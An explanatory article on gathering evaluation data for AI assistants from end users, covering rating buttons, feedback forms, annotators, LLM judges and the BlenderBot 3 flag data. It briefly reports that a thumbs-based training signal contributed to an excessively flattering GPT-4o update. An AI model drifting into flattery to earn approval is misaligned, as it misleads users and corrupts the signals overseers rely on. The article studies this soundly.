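# Collecting evaluation data for language model assistants from the people who use them

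## What evaluation data from users is

Evaluation data from users is a record of how people respond to an AI assistant's answers, together with the answers themselves, which a team uses to judge how well the assistant works. Some people press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Others ask the same thing again in different words, complain, choose between two answers, or close the window. The data comes from end users, who use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for their own purposes and aren't paid to judge them. Companies and researchers rely partly on this data because users make requests that nobody at the company wrote down in advance.

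The other common way to judge a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed method of scoring. Benchmarks are repeatable, and a team can run one before any user sees the model, but they only cover questions that somebody thought to include. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of what software developers type to a coding assistant, draws a parallel with web search, where engineers first rated search engines by measures such as index size and learned more once they studied logs of real queries.

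Real requests also differ from test questions. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) contains 7,400 test cases built from the logs of a Chinese assistant. More than 70% run over several turns (a turn is one message, by the user or the assistant), while well-known benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a single exchange. Users also need the answer for a real task, such as running code or sending a letter, so they may notice a fault that a tester would overlook.

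Few test designers look for some of those faults. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, had college students report on their own ChatGPT conversations, stating what they wanted and whether they got it. Of 194 conversations, 45 failed. In 15 of these, the assistant answered a different question from the one the student meant, and in 10 the student kept trying without success. Only 7 were factual errors, the kind that a test with an answer key catches best. The mix of faults is more useful than the 23.1% failure rate, which is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails these students overall because they chose which conversations to report.

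### The signals, and three uses of one click

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a comment or a vote. A flag is a user's mark that an answer is bad, with or without a reason. Implicit feedback is evidence of a judgement in what the user says or does next, such as rephrasing the request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used it in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* because asking people directly can disrupt what they are doing. In a pairwise vote, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks one. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives each user one of two versions of the assistant and compares what the two groups do, so users don't have to judge anything.

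A single click can serve three purposes. The first is measurement, such as checking whether this month's version drew more thumbs-down than last month's. The second is finding faults to fix, where one flag with a clear comment may lead an engineer to a broken feature. The third is training the model to produce more of what users approved of. Anthropic tells users of Claude that when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it stores the whole conversation and may use this feedback to analyse how effective its services are, do research, study user behaviour and train models. OpenAI may also train on the whole conversation when a user presses either button, even if that user has opted out of training.

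These purposes need different data. Measurement needs a representative sample, but fault-finding does not, since one good report is enough to reveal a fault. Training can also spoil measurement, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to score well on thumbs-up whether or not its answers got better. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) recount in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that in 2025 OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the causes of an excessively flattering GPT-4o update.

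### A wrong date and a thank-you

Suppose a user asks an assistant when her tax return is due. The assistant gives a wrong date without hedging, and she writes "thanks" and leaves.

The case is invented, but it resembles errors that testers have found. *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock's article for the personal-finance site NerdWallet, reports on 63 conversations with three chatbots. On questions with one correct answer, the chatbots got nearly everything right. On others, they gave a standard deduction that was off by almost $3,000 and told people to file in the wrong state, and one didn't mention the April 15 deadline to a first-time filer. The British consumer organisation Which? found that two AI tools gave outdated capital gains tax rates.

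The assistant's maker would probably learn little from the user's thank-you. If she pressed a button at all, it would probably be the thumbs-up, because she has no reason to doubt the date. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Their opinions changed a lot only when the researchers told them whether the answer was correct. Among participants who had seen some cue about the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points after they learned that the answer was wrong. These people were judging a screenshot of somebody else's question, and a taxpayer might take more care over her own, but she asked because she did not know the date, so she may still not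 notice a wrong one.

Her next message looks just as good, since a simple program that sorts messages into praise and complaint would count "thanks" as praise. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies how a small model learns from users' reactions, uses a stricter rule. It does not treat thanks for the effort, silence, or moving on without comment as a clear verdict on the result. Under that rule, the tax conversation may drop out of the data, but it does not count as a failure.

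A satisfaction score that a model estimates from the text of the whole conversation would also miss the failure. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes a customer who stayed civil about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then gave the lowest possible rating. The model had estimated that customer's satisfaction at 4 out of 5. That customer knew something was wrong, but the taxpayer will only find out months later, perhaps from a penalty notice. Her case is an invisible failure, which means the user gives no open sign afterward that anything went wrong.

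### The end user and the annotator

An annotator, a person whom the team asks to judge an answer afterward under written instructions, could catch the wrong date. He has time to look up the tax authority's calendar, which the user did not do. But he has to guess what she wanted. He may not know which country she lives in, whether she meant her own return or her company's, or whether she already had an extension. End users know what they wanted from an answer but often cannot tell whether they got it.

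Two studies measured how badly outsiders guess what people feel. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers assigned to their own posts with the labels that other people and language models gave. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) is closer to the task of judging an assistant's answers than labeling emotions is. It asked outsiders to judge conversations with systems that recommend products. On the user's satisfaction, they reached 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 0.67 is the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

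Many teams now replace annotators with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. LLM judges are fast and cheap, but they have the same limitation as annotators. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had two models repair them, once with simulated user feedback and once without. For the cases where only the repair with feedback removed the error, they had a judge choose the better repair. The judge chose correctly 81% of the time for the weaker model's repairs, but only 55% of the time for those of the stronger model, whose remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

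With complaints from real conversations, the figures fell to 54% and 34%. These two figures are less reliable because another model judged whether a repair had worked, and its agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of only 0.24 for real complaints, against 0.81 for the planted errors. Even going by the planted-error figures alone, a user's complaint can contain information that a capable judge does not get from reading the answers.

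### From event to finding

Several steps separate a user's reaction from a statement such as "one answer in ten is bad," and each can introduce its own error.

Users may barely read the assistant's answer. Hong and colleagues treat a follow-up as a sign of skimming if it arrives implausibly fast for the length of the answer. It can also be unclear what a rating refers to when the screen shows several things. When an AI feature on eBay returned text with recommended listings, Frik and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below referred to the listings, everything on the screen, or the feature as a whole.

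The user may then react, but usually does not. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found that users pressed the dislike button 65 times and repeated a request 10,337 times. Customers rated 5.55% of the 70,450 support conversations that Potteiger analysed. If the users who respond differ from those who do not, the data will have selection bias, and collecting more responses of the same kind will not remove it.

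Next the company stores the reaction in a log, which records the conversation and details such as the time, the model version and any rating. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a complaint concerns the current model or an earlier one. The log may also lack part of the context. Anthropic keeps the conversation and the model settings with feedback from its commercial customers, but not the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, so somebody reviewing a complaint about a bad summary may not have the document that was summarized. Ojewale and colleagues lost 12 of their 206 reports because the links to the conversations had stopped working.

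A reviewer, human or model, then decides whether the answer was bad and why. In 11 of the 45 failed student conversations, two researchers could not say what had gone wrong, even though they had both the transcript and the student's own note.

The last step is estimation, in which someone uses the reviewed cases to make a claim about all answers. The usual mistake is to treat the flagged answers as representative of the rest.

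### Precision, recall and base rate

Three quantities keep the flagged answers and the rest apart. Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, and suppose users flag 40.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 890 | 960 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad, flagged or not (100 in 1,000, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad (30 in 40, or 75%). Recall is the share of bad answers that users flagged (30 in 100, or 30%). The easiest number to put on a dashboard is a fourth measure, the share of all answers that users flagged (40 in 1,000, or 4%).

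A team that reviews only the 40 flagged answers can measure the precision of the flags but not their recall. To estimate recall, it also has to review unflagged answers. If it reviews a random sample of 200 of the 960 unflagged answers, it should find about 15 bad ones, which scales up to roughly 70 across all 960. Adding the bad answers among the 40 flagged gives a base rate of about 10%.

Precision also falls when the base rate of bad answers falls. Suppose the assistant improves until only 20 answers in 1,000 are bad, and users still flag 30% of bad answers and about 1% of good ones. They now flag 6 bad answers and 11 good ones, so precision drops from 75% to 35% even though users are as careful as before.

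The same arithmetic applies when a model flags the answers. Hong and colleagues tried 26 general-purpose models as judges. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 61.5% of the answers that had drawn a negative reaction from users and 89.1% of those that had drawn a positive one. Half the answers in their test set were bad, and on such a set about 85% of the judge's "bad" verdicts are right. On the thousand answers above, the same judge would mark about 62 bad answers and 98 good ones as bad, so 39% of its "bad" verdicts would be right.

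Potteiger, whose study comes from a company that sells this kind of analysis, reports on 3,911 real support conversations that customers had rated, 9.08% of them low. A model that read the text found 31% of the low-rated conversations, and 51% of the conversations it flagged had a low rating. It agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a conversation had gone well, but calling every conversation a success would have done about as well.

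All three quantities depend on what counts as a bad answer. Potteiger's standard is the customer's own rating, under which the answer with the wrong tax date would probably count as good. If answers are judged on whether the date was right, it belongs among the 70 bad answers that nobody flagged.

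## Rating buttons and feedback forms inside the product

Most AI assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and pressing one often opens a short form that asks for details. The design of the buttons and the form affects who finds them, what people use them for, and how much a team can learn from the feedback.

### What a thumbs-down can mean

A user may press thumbs-down because an answer was wrong, was correct but not what she wanted, took too long, refused her request or offended her. Unless she adds an explanation, the log contains the same event in every case.

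*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) illustrates how mixed the reasons for a dislike can be. The researchers put a tool online in which a language model reads a scientific paper and comments on its faults. Users could like or dislike each comment, and they disliked 283 over thirteen weeks. A language model then sorted these by likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

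| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The comment described a fault that was not there | 109 | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| The comment was correct but trivial | 49 | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded detail that the paper could reasonably omit | 43 | 15.2% |
| The tool had misread the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

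The precision of a dislike therefore depends on how a team defines a bad comment. If "bad" means false, including the misread files, 45% of the disliked comments were bad. If it also covers trivial and unreasonable comments, 77% were. These shares are uncertain because nobody asked the users why they clicked. An author who dismissed a "correct" comment may have had information about the paper that the model lacked.

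The same tool had a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users resolved 41% of the comments they disliked but 24% of those they liked, which suggests some pressed it to get rid of comments they disagreed with. If so, a count of resolved comments would include both faults users fixed and advice they rejected.

Evidence from typed complaints suggests that refusals don't cause many thumbs-down ratings. Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about as common in conversations with negative feedback as in those with positive feedback. When they read the conversations, they also found users praising the model for complying with requests that it should have refused, so a positive reaction can mark an answer that the company would count as a failure.

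### What the user is rating

A single pair of buttons cannot show which part of a long answer the user objected to, such as one false sentence among nine sound paragraphs. The software company HighLevel explains in its help page *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses* that a rating covers the whole answer, including any table, card or diagram, but few users are likely to read the page before they click.

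The confusion Frik and colleagues found over eBay's mix of text and listings also arose on simpler screens. When only one generated item was in view, some participants thought they were rating that item and others the feature that produced it. Placing the thumbs buttons on top of a generated image made participants more likely to think they were rating the image, though not all did.

One remedy is to give each part of an answer its own buttons, as the paper-reviewing tool did with its comments. The eBay staff who assessed feedback forms for Frik and colleagues worried that users would mix up several sets of buttons and need more time to rate everything. Frik and colleagues still suggest separate, labeled buttons for complex pages, though they expect users to leave some feedback in the wrong place.

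Faults that build up over a conversation are harder to report, because many of the inspected products let users rate a single text answer but few let them rate the entire chat. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, a help page for the AI search engine Perplexity, Gomez lists loss of context within a thread among the faults users should report. Users report it with a flag icon below an individual answer, so a reviewer may have to read back several turns to find what the assistant forgot.

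### How Frik and colleagues tested feedback forms

Few researchers have studied these forms with the people who use them. Frik and colleagues first inspected 40 products with generative AI features, most of them widely used. Eight, including those of Tripadvisor, Yelp and Walmart, had no dedicated way to give feedback on the AI feature as of March 2025. For the other 32, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the researchers recorded 16 aspects of the design, such as where the buttons were and which reasons a user could choose.

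Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, product managers and legal staff, watched recordings of feedback forms in use. Each scored three of twelve products against 11 heuristics (rules of thumb for usable design), such as making it obvious where to start. The four-point scale had no neutral option.

The researchers then built a clickable prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users in one-hour video interviews. Each participant watched a clip of an AI feature, imagined it had gone wrong in a particular way, such as producing biased or inaccurate text, and thought aloud while showing how they would tell eBay about it. The researchers changed some wording and screens between sessions, so not everyone saw the same version.

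All the assessors and participants were eBay staff or customers. The 13 users were aged 36 to 70, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay funded the work, employs two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the other two ran the user tests.

The researchers asked participants to report an imagined problem. The study can therefore show that people overlook a button or misread a label, but not how many would have pressed the button on their own or whether the new form would produce more accurate reports.

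### Where the button sits and what it looks like

All 13 participants noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons placed below the AI's output. They took longer to make sense of buttons above it, because they read the screen from top to bottom. Some overlooked buttons on top of an image when the colors blended. Buttons were also hard to find when they appeared only after the user hovered over the answer, pressed and held it, or opened a menu. On a long page, however, people who stop scrolling before the end don't see buttons at the bottom.

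A text label, especially in bold, made the buttons easier to notice. Many participants understood from "Give feedback" that they could explain themselves as well as vote. The staff found labels such as "Report" and "How'd we do?" vague. Frik and colleagues advise against naming the buttons "Like" or "Helpful" because users may then focus on taste or usefulness and overlook problems such as bias.

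Participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. They found a five-star scale too fine for the question and were unsure what the stars referred to. A text link was less noticeable and did not allow a quick vote. When the researchers added a flag beside the thumbs, some participants could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. However, people with a serious or technical problem to report sometimes passed over the thumbs because they thought the thumbs were for voting.

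The placement and design of feedback buttons can distort comparisons over time. If a company moves its buttons out of a menu, the number of thumbs-down may rise even if the answers are no worse. Some products asked for both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback in the mobile app, so their share of negative ratings would rise as people moved from the website to the app.

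### One click or a fuller account

A detailed form tells the team more about the reason for a rating than a single click does, but the extra effort discourages people from responding. Designers usually compromise by asking in two steps. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a pattern that Amazon Web Services publishes for designers, first asks users to choose thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs-down opens a box with reasons to choose from and an optional text field.

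Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all let users mark a response as bad and then say what was wrong with it. Gemini users click "Good response" or "Bad response" and can then choose a reason, write a comment and include files they had uploaded, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-down can select an issue from a list, according to OpenAI. For Claude, *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a walkthrough by an outside company, Guideflow, describes a menu of issue types and a field for details.

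Far fewer users write comments than click rating buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, while 29% had written a comment through the feedback form. Both figures are probably much higher than among users in general, because the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback and recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts. The difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

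Users who give a reason for their rating may also differ from those who only click. Suppose 1,000 users press thumbs-down, 950 because of an error and 50 because the answer offended them. If 10% of the users who saw an error and 60% of the offended users choose a reason, the team receives 95 reports of errors and 30 of offense. Offense then accounts for 24% of the stated reasons but only 5% of the thumbs-down ratings.

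Making the reason compulsory would not necessarily fix this. Several participants in the eBay study suggested it, one of them because the word "optional" gives people an excuse not to answer. Frik and colleagues advise against it, since users who think they have to explain their vote may close the form without sending even the vote. If the product stores the vote only when the user presses "Send," rather than at the first click, every abandoned form is a lost rating.

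Better interface design may get people to say more in their feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they named common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with six aids to address these barriers and had 20 people do tasks with it and with ordinary ChatGPT. People gave better feedback, and gave it more often, when they had the aids.

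Users gave that feedback to the assistant in the middle of a task, where a clearer complaint could get them a better answer immediately. A comment sent to the company doesn't have that immediate benefit. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments, only 11.2% had received any follow-up from OpenAI. Some eBay participants doubted that anyone would read their comments, and the staff noticed that forms seldom mentioned any benefit to the user.

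### Fixed reasons or free text

When users choose a reason from a fixed list, a team can count the responses as soon as they arrive and send each to the people responsible. Most participants in the eBay study liked having a list and thought eight options was a reasonable length. But counting works only if users understand the options in the same way. The staff had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate," and found labels in existing products, such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal," unclear or too technical. In the prototype, participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and did not think of harassment or bullying.

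Most participants also did not realize, or were unsure, that they could choose several reasons. A user who chose only one would report an answer that was both inaccurate and offensive as just one of the two. Checkboxes helped somewhat, and Frik and colleagues recommend adding the instruction "Choose all that apply."

Most people who saw a list of feedback reasons written for one particular feature found it more relevant than the general list, but a company that wants to compare features needs the same options everywhere. Frik and colleagues also suggest moving popular reasons to the top and rewording or dropping rare ones. This saves users time, but reasons near the top may attract more clicks because of their position, so counts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

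Options for harm and bias were the least visible. Every list the researchers inspected covered the quality of the output, such as its accuracy or tone, but only some covered harmful, biased or offensive content, and some of those placed it below the first level of the menu. If a form has no option for bias, a month without reports of bias is little evidence that the answers were unbiased.

Adding a separate option for every kind of harm did not work well either. Participants who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate," and several doubted that they could recognize a breach of copyright or privacy. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend broader options, such as "Offensive or biased." Someone would then have to read the flagged answers to count the complaints that concerned bias alone.

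Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the feedback form narrows what people report. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked for reports of risks and harms and ran a contest with prizes for them. Yet among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common listed motive was contributing to AI development, and the least common was social or ethical concerns. By May 2024, ChatGPT showed users a set of categories where it had earlier shown an open text box.

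The survey did not compare two designs, so it does not establish that the design caused this pattern. Users may encounter wrong answers and bugs more often than ethical problems, and people recruited on AI forums may care especially about performance. The 2023 form also had checkboxes based on the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless," so users could already mark an answer as harmful. Users may need an explicit option to report harm, but having one did not make ethical concerns prominent.

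A free-text box can reveal faults missing from the list of reasons, but users have to understand what the box is for. When its label asked for "any other feedback," some eBay participants thought it was only for problems not on the list, so they might not have explained the reason they had just chosen. A box two or three rows high suggested that the company wanted a short reply. Several participants thought feedback was most likely to be useful if it included both a reason, which the company could use for sorting, and a comment giving the specifics.

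### Asking people or waiting for them

Rating buttons under an answer collect feedback only from users who choose to give it. *Reading Between the Lines* describes such ratings as ideal in theory but an unfulfilled promise in practice. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 people said why they had not given feedback through ChatGPT's interface. The most common reason, which 34.6% gave, was that they did not know they could.

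A direct question reaches people who would not look for a feedback button. In 2023, ChatGPT asked users who regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same. In the survey, 62.9% had responded to this question at some point, more than twice as many as had written a comment. Responding took one click, and the question appeared when the user had just seen both answers. But it covered only requests that users had chosen to repeat, presumably often because the first answer had disappointed them.

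Asking for feedback after every answer would leave none out, but it would soon annoy users. It might also lower the quality of the data, since people may click anything to dismiss the question. Frik and colleagues' guidelines warn against making users give feedback before they can continue.

Asking for ratings after a small random sample of conversations avoids most of the annoyance. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day and asks for a rating after one in 200. That makes 5,000 requests, and if 20% of users respond, the team gets 1,000 ratings a day. If 10% of those ratings are bad, the margin of sampling error is about two percentage points. Someone with five conversations a day would be asked about once every 40 days.

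The margin of error does not account for the 80% who ignored the question and may have had different experiences. But the team knows whom it asked, so it can check whether respondents and non-respondents had similar requests, devices and conversation lengths. With a rating button that simply stays on screen, the team cannot distinguish users who saw it and had no complaint from users who never noticed it.

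### One route or two for serious harm

A report that an assistant encouraged self-harm should be reviewed sooner than a complaint about tone, so some companies set up a separate route for serious reports. InSkill, a smaller vendor, explains in *Evaluating Responses* that flagging an answer sends it to the company, while a thumbs-down does not trigger an immediate review. Only users of its web portal can flag answers, so people who use only the app cannot.

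The main assistants differ in how far they separate reports of harmful or illegal content from ordinary ratings. ChatGPT users can press thumbs-down and choose "Safety or Legal concern," or use a separate web form. Gemini offers "Offensive / Unsafe" among its reasons for a bad response but puts legal complaints in another menu. For Gemini inside its office software, Google separates reports of spam, fraud and illegal content from ratings.

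Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells users to report unhelpful answers with the thumbs-down button or by email. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* gives an email address for safety issues and a web form for content that breaks the company's policies or the law. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* directs users to the thumbs-down button for incorrect answers and to a separate form for harmful or illegal content.

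A separate route helps only if people can find it and use it. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, reporting a legal problem usually took more steps and more reading than giving other feedback. But some participants who had a harmful answer to report ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a "Report" option, so they would at first have missed a form reachable only through the thumbs. The researchers recommend covering harm in the ordinary feedback form and also offering "Report a problem" in a menu.

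Someone also has to act on the feedback. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up an account for an invented 13-year-old in Ireland and reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders through OpenAI's web form. The group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which did not identify the report it was answering. OpenAI may have reviewed the other reports without replying, so the test does not show how many its staff read.

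Separate reporting routes also make reports of harm harder to count. If users report the worst answers through a web form or by email, the thumbs-down data will make the assistant look safer than it is. A team has to combine the reports from all the routes and remove duplicates where one user reported the same answer twice.

### What to store with each rating

Suppose another user receives a wrong tax date, as in the earlier example. He has a letter from the tax authority in front of him, so he notices the mistake and presses thumbs-down. The log must record more than his click if a reviewer is to make use of it weeks later.

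| What to store | In this case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | The exact text, with the wrong date | The model may give a different answer if someone repeats the request |
| Model version and settings | The version in use, with web search turned off | The fault may belong to an old version or to a missing search |
| Context | His earlier message that he lives in Ireland | A reviewer might otherwise check another country's deadline |
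| Reason | "Inaccurate," with the date in his letter | The reviewer knows which claim to check |
| How the rating arose | Mobile app, unprompted, version of the form | A change in the form might otherwise look like a change in the answers |

Context is the hardest of these to define. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of ratings from Claude users, analyzed all the turns before the rated message, which would include the user's remark about Ireland. Anthropic also stores any custom style or preferences with a rated conversation. These can change what a complaint means, since an answer that seems too short to a reviewer may be what the user requested in those settings.

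Uploaded files and connected services raise the same problem. When a user sends feedback, Google, unlike Anthropic, also collects personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. Google's reviewers can therefore check a summary of an email against the email itself, but the user gives up more privacy.

Users tend to assume that the company already has the information it needs. Many of the eBay participants said they probably wouldn't attach a screenshot, some because they expected the session record to provide the context. Users who report a problem by email have to supply everything themselves. Anthropic asks people who write about safety issues to include enough detail to reproduce the problem, which is hard for someone who has closed the conversation and can't remember the exact wording.

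The reason field is more useful if it includes what the user expected. Gomez asks Perplexity's users for the address of the query, a description of the error and the expected result. The expected result gives a reviewer a specific claim to check, though the user may be mistaken, as some authors probably were when they rejected correct comments on their papers.

The log should also record when users change or withdraw a rating. If the system stores only the first click, it will count complaints that users believe they have taken back. Some eBay participants wanted a way to withdraw feedback they had sent in anger. In some of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, clicking a filled thumb emptied it, with no explanation of whether this canceled the rating.

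Finally, the team needs to know how many answers had rating buttons, including those nobody rated. The researchers who ran the paper-reviewing tool knew it had shown 27,587 comments, so they could calculate that users voted on 2.5% of them. Without the total, a team that gets twice as many thumbs-down in a month can't tell whether it simply showed twice as many answers.

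## Checking flagged answers with several annotators

After an answer is flagged, someone has to decide whether it was really bad. Teams often ask several annotators about each answer, because a single verdict may be a mistake or a matter of taste. The annotators may disagree for either reason, so the team also has to decide how to combine their verdicts and how far to trust the result.

### BlenderBot 3 and its feedback form

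The fullest public record of such a check comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Meta published both the users' flags and other people's verdicts on the same messages, which companies seldom do. Unlike current assistants, BlenderBot 3 was used mostly for casual conversation, and its answers were much worse than theirs.

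In *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message from the bot. A thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or advertising, and other. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed 227,637 conversations from the first fifteen weeks. About 31% of users gave feedback, but on few messages. The researchers reported that users liked 2.6% of the bot's messages and disliked 2.2%. The figure for likes seems to exclude hostile conversations, since their breakdown gives 2.3% for all conversations.

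To check this feedback, the researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge samples of messages as good or bad. Three workers judged each message, and the majority decided. The workers did the same task for messages with and without feedback. This matters because annotators who know that a user complained may look for a fault.

### What the flags caught

For each kind of feedback, Xu and colleagues published the number of messages that received it and the share that the crowdworkers judged good. Multiplying the number of messages by the remaining share gives an estimate of how many were bad.

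| User's reaction | Messages | Share bad | Estimated bad messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 17.5% | 461,640 |
| Liked | 51,338 | 10.3% | 5,288 |
| Flagged as off topic | 21,584 | 61.6% | 13,296 |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 2,272 | 54.2% | 1,231 |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 26,747 | 46.8% | 12,518 |
| Flagged for another reason | 5,195 | 29.5% | 1,533 |
| All messages | 2,745,078 | 18.1% | 495,506 |

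The four flagged rows total 55,798 messages, of which about 28,578 were bad. The flags' precision was therefore 28,578 / 55,798, or 51%, against a base rate of 18%. Their recall was 28,578 / 495,506, or about 6%.

Users flagged 5.8% of the bad messages and 1.2% of the good ones. Bad messages were therefore almost three times as common among the flagged messages as in a random sample, but counting only the flags would miss about 94% of the bad messages. Likes were less informative, since the crowdworkers approved of 90% of the liked messages and 82.5% of those with no reaction.

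### When the user and the annotators disagree

The crowdworkers disagreed with users about almost half the messages the users flagged. Some of these users may have had good reasons for flagging them that the crowdworkers could not see.

Users and workers agreed most often about messages flagged as off topic, which a stranger can judge by reading the conversation. They agreed least about messages flagged for "other" reasons, 70% of which the workers considered good. That menu option did not specify what the user objected to. A user who flagged a message as incorrect may have known that the bot had described her home town wrongly, while a worker would have had to look it up. Other users may have flagged a true statement because they disliked it, or pressed the button to see what would happen.

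Whose verdict should count depends on what the team wants to know. Annotators are better placed to check facts, users are better placed to say whether an answer served their purpose, and someone who knows the company's rules should judge whether an answer broke them. A single choice between "good" and "bad" mixes these questions, so a team learns more by asking them separately. The team should also let annotators answer "cannot tell," because those who don't know what the user wanted would otherwise have to guess, and their guesses would count as verdicts.

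Users and crowdworkers also differed about BlenderBot 3's successor, BlenderBot 3x, which Xu and colleagues trained partly on crowdworkers' verdicts. Crowdworkers who compared the two versions judged 14.7% of BlenderBot 3's messages bad and 5.6% of BlenderBot 3x's. Among users who tried both versions, the share of messages flagged fell only from 1.63% to 1.40%, and users flagged more of BlenderBot 3x's messages as nonsensical.

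The comparison with users covered only 957 conversations, so chance could explain these small changes. But a model that has learned what crowdworkers approve of should also do well when crowdworkers grade it, so their grades may show more improvement than users experienced.

### Majority voting and shared errors

Majority voting removes many random mistakes. Suppose three annotators each judge 80% of answers correctly and make mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. With five annotators, the figure rises to 94.2%.

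Majority voting reduces accuracy when the typical annotator is wrong more often than right. If a type of answer is so hard to judge that each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

Shared errors also limit how accurate voting can be. Suppose each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but one answer in ten contains an error that every annotator misses. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%, and adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 90%. The wrong tax date from the earlier example could easily be such an error, since it looks plausible and annotators who don't check a calendar will all accept it.

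Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a shared error of this sort. They asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers from several language models and carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the model had a hidden instruction to sound authoritative. The researchers admit their own verdicts are not strictly unbiased. The models are also old, but newer ones can sound just as confident when wrong.

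The same crowdworkers had trouble telling one kind of fault from another. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer that belonged to a different question, they rightly marked it as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in it, although the mismatch didn't affect whether its claims were true. A bad first impression had apparently influenced their other judgments.

When bad answers are rare, good answers mistakenly marked bad inflate the count, as they did for the model judge in the earlier example. If 10% of answers are bad, a single annotator who is right 80% of the time would mark 26% of answers bad. A majority vote of three such annotators would mark 18% bad, and a majority vote of five would mark 15%. Judging more answers does not reduce this excess, because the same rate of mistakes applies to every new batch.

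The BlenderBot figures may have the same problem. If each crowdworker was right 80% of the time, independently of the others, their majority vote would have labeled 10.4% of the good messages as bad. Correcting for that lowers the estimated share of bad messages from 18% to about 10% and raises the estimated recall of the flags from 6% to about 11%. The 80% is an assumption, but with or without the correction, users left the great majority of bad messages unflagged.

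Results also depend on the voting rule. In an early check of BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. The workers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Under the majority rule that Xu and colleagues used later, the figures were 51% and 90%. The samples also differed, so the rule may not explain the whole change. But if each of three workers independently has a 50% chance of disliking a message, there is a 50% chance that a majority will dislike it and an 87.5% chance that at least one will.

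### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually report how often their annotators agreed. The raw percentage can mislead when most answers are good, since two annotators who write "good" almost every time will agree on most answers without reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

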